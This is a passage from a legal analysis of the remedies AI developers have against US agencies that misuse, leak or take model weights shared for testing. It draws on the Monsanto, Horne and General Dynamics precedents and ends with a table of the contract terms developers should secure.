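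Suppose a developer gives CAISI its weights under a memorandum that mentions only testing and research, and the NSA then uses the model to hack foreign networks. The developer would be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972, expecting limits that the government had never promised. The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality" and offers even less assurance about internal use. NIST said it drafted the 2026 agreements with enough "flexibility" to respond quickly to advances in AI. That flexibility may help testers, but it could make it harder for a developer to prove what the agency promised.

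If officials published the weights instead, the developer would have a better case than Monsanto did. The Court thought Monsanto should have foreseen disclosure partly because the government had long regulated pesticides, whereas Congress has barely regulated frontier AI. Justice O'Connor argued that the criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act gave companies good reason to expect secrecy even before 1972. No other justice joined her, but a developer could make the same argument.

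Suppose a license lets the agency test the model for 30 days on one network and requires it to keep the weights secret. If the agency published them, the developer could point to an explicit promise, as Monsanto could for the data it submitted between 1972 and 1978. Its claim would be strong, although a court might treat it as a breach of contract rather than a taking. If the license instead allowed "any lawful government purpose", the developer would have almost no claim over a lawful military operation it opposed, because the license would not exclude that use.

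The promise also has to come from someone with the power to make it. Monsanto could rely on a statute, but a developer may have only an expressly non-binding memorandum or an assurance from an official who could not bind the agency.

Even a strong promise would not entitle a company to compensation for every loss that follows a disclosure. The Court explained that when sales fall because published data reveal that a product is harmful, the loss occurs because the product is worth less to customers, not because competitors learned its secret. CAISI would therefore probably not have to compensate a developer for revealing that its model could help someone build a weapon, even if customers left as a result.

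A company whose model the government takes by force has a better claim to compensation, because it never accepted any conditions. It can also ask a court to block the taking if no law authorized it. If Congress did authorize the taking, courts normally let it proceed and leave the owner to sue for payment, which is why the Supreme Court overturned Monsanto's injunction.

A developer that reluctantly shares a model falls between these positions. The Court treated Monsanto's later submissions as voluntary because the company received permission to sell pesticides in return and could have kept its data secret by selling only abroad. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, who had to hand over part of their crop to sell the rest. It reasoned that selling an ordinary product is not a special government benefit. A developer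 that had to share a model before releasing it could argue that its position is closer to the raisin growers' than to Monsanto's.

### Who can sue, and for what

Even a developer with a good claim may not be able to get what it most wants, which is to keep the model secret.

| Problem | Who can act | Where | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency plans to release secrets | The developer, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Federal district court | An order stopping the release |
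| An official deliberately leaks secrets | Federal prosecutors, under the Trade Secrets Act | Federal district court | A fine, prison and dismissal; no payment to the developer |
| An agency breaks a binding license | The developer | Usually the Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| An agency takes a trade secret for public use | The developer | Court of Federal Claims | Money |
| Careless staff expose the model | The developer, under the Federal Tort Claims Act | Federal district court | Money, unless an exception protects the agency |

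A developer can stop a release only if it learns of the plan in time. The Pentagon agency gave Chrysler five days' warning, and the company sued on the day the release was due. If someone steals a model, the developer gets no warning, and a court cannot retrieve weights that are already on the internet.

Negligence claims are uncertain, because the Federal Tort Claims Act shields the government from suits over many decisions that involve official judgment. An agency could argue that how much to spend on security was such a decision. But in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), an appeals court let a drug company pursue a claim after the Food and Drug Administration put information on its website that the company considered secret.

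Money is a poor remedy for a leaked model. The developer and the government would disagree about what the weights were worth, and the government could argue that newer models would soon have made them obsolete. Compensation would not stop thieves from removing the model's safeguards, and it would go to the developer rather than to the people the thieves harmed.

Misuse on a classified network would be even harder to challenge, because the developer might never find out about it. If the developer did sue, the government could argue that the evidence was too secret for court. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over the Pentagon's cancellation of a stealth aircraft contract, the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit because resolving a key part of the dispute would have exposed military secrets.

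Executive Order 14409 does not give developers another remedy, because Section 5(c), in the Federal Register text, rules out any enforceable rights under the order. This wording is standard in executive orders and does not cancel rights from the Constitution, a statute or a contract. But if officials put the order's "appropriate" protections only in the unpublished framework, a developer probably could not sue over a breach unless a binding agreement contained the same promises. Ropes & Gray advised developers in June to examine these terms closely before taking part.

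### Terms to get in writing

A developer that wants enforceable limits needs a binding agreement that covers at least six subjects and is signed by an official with authority to make it. The examples below include only terms that officials, companies or the press have described.

| Term | What the agreement should settle | Known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the agency may only test the model or also use it in operations, and whether it may train other models on the answers | Some: OpenAI's Pentagon contract restricts certain uses, and Google's reportedly has weaker wording. No limits are known for CAISI |
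| Users | Which agencies, contractors and foreign partners may have access | Some: OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement |
| Copies | How many copies the agency may make, where it may keep them and who may move them | Some: OpenAI says its Pentagon contract allows only cloud deployment. No limit on the number of copies is known |
| Retention | How long the agency may keep weights, transcripts and test results | None |
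| Deletion | When the agency must destroy its copies, including backups, and how it must prove this | None |
| Notice | How quickly the agency must report a theft, an unauthorized use or a request to release records | None |

The unpublished agreements may contain more of these terms. Without a notice requirement, a developer might not learn that an agency had broken the other terms until too late to limit the damage. A 1987 executive order already requires agencies to notify companies, in most cases, before releasing confidential business information under FOIA, but it does not cover thefts.
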